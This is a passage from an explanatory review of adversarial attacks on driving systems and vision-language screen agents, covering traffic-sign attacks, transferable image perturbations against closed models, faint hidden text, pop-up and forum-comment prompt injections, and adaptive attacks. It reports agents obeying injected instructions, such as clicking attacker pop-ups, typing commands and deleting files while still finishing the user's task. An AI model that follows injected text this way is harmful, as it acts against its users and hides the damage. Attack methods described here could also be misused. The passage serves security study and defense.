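*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a later study by several of the same researchers, tested stop-sign and speed-limit attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers computed the attacks on public detectors because they couldn't inspect the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the papers that introduced the attacks tested their transfer to other models.

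The researchers suspected that the cars stored signs in memory. To check, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted to the hidden sign after 60 seconds. The researchers call this spatial memorization because the car keeps the sign in memory until it passes the sign's location, rather than for a fixed time.

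This memory makes real signs harder to hide and fake signs easier to plant. Suppose there are m moments at which the car could store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each one independently with probability p. Then:

Pr(a real sign stays hidden) = pᵐ

Pr(a fake sign enters memory) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With five moments and p = 50%, the attacker hides a real sign about 3% of the time and plants a fake one about 97% of the time. When the researchers applied the first formula to measurements of three older hiding attacks that had full access to the detector, the success rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1%, and from 47.5% to 5.2%.

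However, memory can't explain all of the failures on the commercial cars. The one car without lasting memory resisted every attack, and both successes were against a car that remembered signs. Poor transfer from the public detectors is at least as plausible an explanation. The cars also drove at only five miles per hour in the tests, which gave them unusually long to detect each sign.

### Steering directly from images

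Some driving systems have no separate tracker. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) reports tests of a small robot car that uses one neural network to pick a target point on the road from each frame, and steers towards it. Over ten trials per attack, the average steering deviation was 0.018 without an attack, 0.27 with a single-step gradient attack and 0.42 with projected gradient descent.

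These tests show that altered frames can affect the car's controls when nothing filters the model's answers, but they heavily favour the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues assume the attacker has already broken into the car's software and can change the frames there. The stated perturbation budget is roughly 57 steps out of 255, far more than in most of the screen studies. The projected gradient descent attack started from random noise and could move each value by only a tenth of that budget, so much of its effect may have come from the noise. The researchers didn't measure whether the car left its lane or hit anything.

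An attacker outside the car has to use something like a printed patch, which can't change from frame to frame. *Off the Rails* (2026) compares one fixed patch with changes fitted to each frame, using recorded driving logs and models that plan a path directly from sensor data. The collision rate was 13.6% with the fixed patch and 38.4% with the fitted changes.

Newer driving models also write out their reasoning before they choose a path. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, in closed-loop simulation on 50 driving clips. The attack corrupted the text instructions with scrambled words, odd capital letters and random character changes, and left the camera images unchanged. It changed the car's path in 72% of runs with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. The results are therefore evidence about how errors spread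 through a driving system, not about altered images.

An attack counted as successful if, for several steps in a row, the car was sufficiently further from the reference path than it had been without the attack. Few of these deviations ended in a crash. For Alpamayo 1, the successful attacks added only about three or four collisions.

In these tests, the closed loop seems to have helped the attacker. When the researchers scored the planned path without letting the car drive it, the attack succeeded in 34% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 11.5% for Alpamayo 1.5, even with up to 100 attempts per case. In closed loop, the attacker had one random attempt at each step, but a small deviation changed the next camera view and could grow. The closed-loop success rate uses a different measure of deviation, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

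The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to their driving. In the tests of planned paths, the attack substantially changed Alpamayo 1's reasoning in 84% of cases, but changes in the reasoning correlated only weakly with changes in the path. As with AgentHijack's target text, scoring the model's text would have overstated the attack's effect on the system's actions.

### What carries over to screen agents

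A screen agent usually chooses its action from the latest screenshot, without a tracker that requires several consistent readings. In this respect, it is more like Nguyen and colleagues' robot car than like a car with a modular pipeline. But the robot car normally gets a new frame 30 times a second and can correct its steering before it has moved far. A screen agent typically sees the next screenshot only after its click has taken effect, and some clicks can't be undone.

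Developers could imitate a tracker by having the agent read a page several times and act only if the answers agree. Rereading the same screenshot would add little, since a model with greedy decoding would normally repeat its mistake. The agent would have to scroll or zoom between readings, much as a car sees a sign from changing distances. An image computed for many positions, as in PRAC or WebMirage, might still fool the model in most of the readings.

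Agents that keep notes are a closer parallel to the formulas for remembered signs. If the agent records the jet ski's true price of 3,500 dollars before the altered photo misleads it, the note may protect the user, as a remembered stop sign protects a driver. If the agent first records the false price of 500 dollars, the seller may need to fool it only once. Unlike the cars, which discard a sign after passing it, an agent may keep that note until the task ends.

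SysAdv's stop-sign attacks began to work when the researchers aimed them at the distances where the car had to decide. WebMirage similarly did better when its search covered only the words that reach the browser. For both cars and agents, a low success rate for an attack designed against the model alone is therefore weak evidence that the whole system would resist an attack designed for that system.

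## Tests on closed models and deployed agents

Nearly all the high success rates so far come from attackers who could inspect the agent's model while computing their images. The jet ski seller often can't, because many agents run on closed models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, whose developers keep the parameters private. The seller can still compute the image on public models and hope that it also works on the closed one, or add text to the photo that any model can read.

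### Images computed on another open model

Han and colleagues computed WebMirage images on one model and tested them on another, using ten pairs of models. In six pairs, the models were closely related, such as two versions of the same model. Closely related models largely share a vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers. Step success was between 81.2% and 93.5% on these six pairs, but only between 4.5% and 23.8% on the four pairs from different families.

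The intended command still became more likely on every model. The table gives the highest and lowest result for each kind of pair. The last column converts the published loss into a typical probability per token, assuming the loss is averaged over the command's tokens, as it was during the search.

| Image computed on | Tested on | Related models | Step success | Typical token of the intended command, before and after |
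|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | CogAgent | Yes | 93.5% | 18%, then 89% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | Yes | 81.2% | 59%, then 83% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | No | 23.8% | 27%, then 68% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | No | 4.5% | 28%, then 41% |

On OpenFlamingo, the typical token's probability more than doubled, but the agent clicked the attacker's listing in less than a quarter of cases. Part of a click command is fixed wording that a model can easily predict. The label in the command determines which product the agent opens, and it may have stayed less likely than another product's label even as the average probability rose.

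Aichberger and colleagues found that a patch can fail even on a model closely related to the ones it was computed for. They spent about 74,000 steps computing one patch for three Llama 3.2 models at once, their original model and two others. With greedy decoding, the patch succeeded every time on new prompts and screens for both added models. It failed on a fourth Llama 3.2 model, although it made that model slightly more likely to output the harmful program. The fourth model was the same size as one of the three and had the same kind of training as another.

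This patch may have transferred worse than WebMirage's images because its target is longer. The patch has to make the model write a 33-token program exactly, while WebMirage needs little more than the right label. If a related model gave each of the 33 tokens a probability of 90%, sampling from it would produce the whole program correctly only about 3% of the time.

The patch's failure also fits earlier research on image jailbreaks, images that get a model to write content it would normally refuse. According to Aichberger and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that such images worked only on the models used to compute them. Rando and colleagues found the same limitation in models that combine image and text at an earlier stage.

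Later attacks have done somewhat better. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports results for jailbreak images computed on the public model Qwen-VL, with each pixel value changed by at most 32 out of 255. On average over four sets of harmful requests, the images led GPT-4o to give unsafe answers in 17.0% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 29.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34.8%. An older attack succeeded in 5.9% to 11.6% of cases. All three closed models are several generations old, and the test scored the text of their answers rather than any action.

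### High success on closed models, measured by captions

Attackers have had much more success when they only want a closed model to misdescribe a picture. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, report some of the highest rates. (This is a different Jia from the author of the tracking study.) The attacker chooses a target picture x\* and alters another picture x until five public encoders represent the two similarly. In simplified notation, the objective is:

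maximise E_t[Σₘ wₘ (cos(gₘ(t(x + δ)), gₘ(x\*)) + 2 · Sₘ(t(x + δ), x\*))], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 16/255 for every pixel value i

gₘ is encoder m's summary of the whole picture. Sₘ measures how well the picture's parts match those of the target, after the method has sorted the parts into ten groups. The transformation t changes the brightness and colour balance, and E_t averages over these changes. As it runs, the search shifts weight wₘ towards encoders on which the match is improving faster. Wu and colleagues' 2024 CLIP attack also used several public models, but it compared only whole pictures with short descriptions.

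In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested the attack on five recent closed models, with 1,000 pairs of pictures per model.

| Model | MPCAttack, an earlier method | The new attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% |

On six slightly older closed models, the new attack averaged 75.0%, while M-Attack, a method from 2025, reached 34.8%. Attacks can therefore improve quickly against models that haven't changed, so a closed model's resistance to one year's attacks is a poor guide to its resistance to the next year's.

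These rates come from a captioning test. Each model received one picture, 224 pixels on a side, and a request to describe it in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then compared that caption with the same model's caption of the target picture. An attack succeeded if the similarity score was at least 0.5, which the researchers treat as a sign that both captions had the same main subject. The test did not show the model any competing products or give it anything to click.

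In Wu and colleagues' 2024 tests, the CLIP attack corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's captions but met the attacker's goal in only 19% of runs, or 10% when the agent used no captions. If the same proportions held today, an attack that corrupted 66.7% of captions would meet its goal in about 33% of runs, or 18% without captions. This estimate is rough because the proportions come from a single old model, and an attack that matches whole pictures might do better or worse in a screenshot.

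The new attack remains largely effective after JPEG compression, which would help it on a real site. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, compression at quality 75 reduced its average success rate on the six older closed models only from 85.5% to 80.3%. The same compression had nearly eliminated PRAC's effect on Qwen3-VL. Jia and colleagues tried six image treatments, and the strongest still left a success rate of 58.7%.

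Other recent transfer studies also do not test actions. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered image of a panda as a dog. In another example, where the original image showed a bird and the target was a tool, the models' descriptions only shifted towards metallic features. One of the paper's tests counts a similarity score of 0.3 as a success, so its success rates are not comparable with those based on a score of 0.5.

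*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) asks models whether an altered picture and an altered text match. It finds small models from the GPT-5 series more resistant than those from the GPT-4.1 series. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones, and attributes this to commercial models differing more from the model used to compute the attack.

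### Text that a model can read

An attacker who can't compute a reliable pixel pattern might write text in the image instead. A pattern of altered pixels depends on how a particular encoder responds, and an encoder from another family may respond differently. Written words mean much the same to every model that can read them, and developers train these models to read screens. Text also survives shrinking and compression as long as it stays legible, and the attacker doesn't need to know the model's parameters or the page's exact layout.

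The words can be too faint for people to notice. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) tested six models on screenshots with the harmless phrase "This is a line of text" drawn over them at opacities from 2% to 20%. According to the paper, people typically can't see text below about 5% opacity. At 2%, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read the phrase in all 20 trials, and the weakest model, AutoGLM-Phone, read it in 18.

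Text this faint fits within the usual perturbation budget. It changes a pixel value by at most 2% of 255, or about 5 steps, at 2% opacity and about 13 steps at 5%, while Wu and colleagues allowed 16. A seller might therefore be able to put exact words into a photo without computing gradients, which the CLIP attack couldn't do. However, in the study a malicious app drew the text over a phone's screen, and small product photos on a shopping page were not tested.

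Reading a neutral phrase is also different from obeying an instruction. The study shows an agent acting on hidden text in only one demonstration, with AppAgent, a phone agent running on GPT-4o. A faint notice got the agent to wait before taking its next screenshot. The malicious app then altered that screenshot, and the agent typed the attacker's text, which ran a harmless command on the connected computer. The demonstration shows that an agent can act on hidden text, but not how often this happens.

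Much larger tests have measured how agents act when the attack is clearly visible text. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) placed pop-ups on the screens of agents built on five closed models from 2024. Each pop-up summarised the user's request and told the agent where to click. On average, agents clicked a pop-up in 86% of the steps where one was visible.

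The researchers then varied the text and tested agents running on GPT-4 Turbo in OSWorld, a test environment for desktop agents, and on GPT-4o in VisualWebArena. The table shows how often the agents clicked.

| Text in the pop-up | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, labelled elements | VisualWebArena, labelled elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the user's request, with the position or label | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
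| Guess at the user's request | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Virus alert | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| "Click here", without a position or label | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |

In the last row, an agent with only a screenshot could presumably read "click here" as easily as the other instructions, but it had to work out the pop-up's position itself and usually failed. Agents with labelled elements did much better. The second row is closer to the situation of the jet ski seller, who doesn't know what the user asked for. Halving the size of the pop-ups made little difference, and the researchers expect the attack to keep working as long as the text is readable.

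The test software ignored clicks on the pop-ups and let the agent continue, so a click shows only that the model chose to click. GPT-4o completed 45.8% of its VisualWebArena tasks with pop-ups, compared with 63.9% without them. A real pop-up could have taken the agent to another site or installed something, so the task scores understate the possible harm.

Text that looks like an ordinary comment works less often. *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to WebMirage, placed such text in 1,111 screenshots from ten phone apps. Across five models, the agent chose the attacker's action in 23.0% to 30.2% of screenshots. GPT-4o-mini, the only closed model tested, had the highest rate. Rates varied more by app than by model, with averages from 20% on TikTok to 43% on Amazon.

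Guo and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how realistic a screenshot looked and whether the attack worked, so a filter that rejects odd-looking images would not reliably remove the dangerous ones. However, the researchers wrote each user request so that at least one comment or similar item was a plausible alternative target, which made the attack easier. Each test also ended after the agent chose one action.

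### How training can stop a readable instruction

Written instructions transfer easily because they tell the agent in words what to do, but this also makes them easier to defend against. Developers can collect many such instructions and train a model to treat them as part of the page rather than as orders from the user. The virus alert may be an early example of this defense working. In VisualWebArena, the alert also appeared in the text description of the pop-up, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training on text made GPT-4o avoid it.

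This kind of training may not protect an agent from a false statement. If the seller writes "500 dollars" in the photo, the agent sees a price that conflicts with the rest of the page, but no instruction that it could reject. WebMirage images also contain no instructions.

Altered pixels can work better than readable text. In Seip and Hein's mock shop, PRAC's altered pixels worked much more often than the words "Choose this product" on a photo. But PRAC's attacker could inspect the model, which adding the words didn't require.

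Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, measured how well newer closed models resist an attacker's instructions during whole tasks. In each of 50 cases, the agent read a forum comment containing the attacker's text while carrying out a user's request on a desktop computer. The attacker's goals included deleting a file and changing a permission. A run counted as a success only if a check of the computer's final state showed that the agent had completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task.

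| Agent's model | One fixed text | New texts, up to ten attempts | New texts that draw on earlier failures, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

The fixed text used urgent commands, which the researchers say newer models recognise and reject. It succeeded eight times against Opus 4.6, twice against Opus 4.8 and never against Gemini. An attacker who adapted the text succeeded against Gemini in more than a quarter of cases, so a developer who tested only the fixed text might wrongly conclude that Gemini was safe.

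The first and last columns differ in both the number of attempts and the quality of the texts. If a text had an independent 4% chance of success each time, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 34% of the time, more than the 24% the adaptive attacker achieved against Opus 4.8. As in the earlier examples, though, repeated attempts are probably not independent. The last two columns are both based on ten attempts, so comparing them gives a fairer measure of how much the attacker gained by learning from failures, which was 14 to 20 percentage points.

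An attacker may not need ten attempts against the final victim. Xiong and colleagues applied the lessons from the main test to 50 new cases, with one attempt at each. The attack succeeded in 48% of cases against Opus 4.6, 20% against Opus 4.8 and 26% against Gemini, compared with 28%, 12% and 6% without those lessons. A seller usually can't watch a stranger's agent fail, but could practise on a private copy of the same agent.

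### Developers' own tests

Developers publish some results of this kind in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. A developer can report either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The SIR rates for up to ten attempts are shares of scenarios.

Both ways of counting are valid. The rate per attempt suits a seller who posts one photo and can't change it, while the rate per scenario suits an attacker who can keep revising the attack.

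A model can also do very well on one test without improving on another. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model had the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan. But its scores on computer-use safety tests fell between those of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

These results are about prompt injection, which usually means instructions placed in content that the agent reads. The agent safety overviews in Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both list prompt injection, malicious use of agents and automated influence operations. Neither lists imperceptibly altered images. A low prompt-injection rate doesn't measure how often altered photos would succeed, because a model could learn to reject every written command and still mistake one product for another.

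### Evidence from real use

Zidong Zhang, the faint-text study's first author, told The Hacker News in July 2026 that the team had no evidence of anyone using its techniques outside a controlled setting. His statement covers seven techniques against five open-source phone agents. The measured attacks required a malicious app on the phone, so his statement is little evidence about altered photos on shopping sites.

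Such attacks could also go unreported. The Hacker News found that none of the five projects had published a security policy, and Zhang said the maintainers had not replied to the team's private warnings. The outlet checked the projects' code about two weeks after the paper appeared and found that the weaknesses it examined were still there.

An altered product photo would be even harder to identify. A user who receives a slightly worse guitar has little reason to suspect an attack, because agents also make poor choices on their own. To find the cause, an investigator would need the screenshot the agent saw and the seller's original photo, and have to repeat the decision many times with each version. An agent that deletes old screenshots would leave too little evidence for this. In the SIR tests, agents completed the user's task in 94% to 98% of cases under attack, so even a changed file could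 escape notice.

A lack of reported incidents would be some evidence that attacks with obvious results, such as unexplained payments, are not frequent. It would be much weaker evidence against occasional diverted purchases. It also couldn't show whether an attack would work if tried, because attackers may prefer methods that are easier than computing an image, including ordinary written instructions.

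Rare successes could still matter if many people used the same agent. Aichberger and colleagues point out that with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers. But the image would have to reach all those users' agents, and the researchers' patches worked only on models used to compute them. If many agents used the same model, an attacker could try a single image against far more of them.
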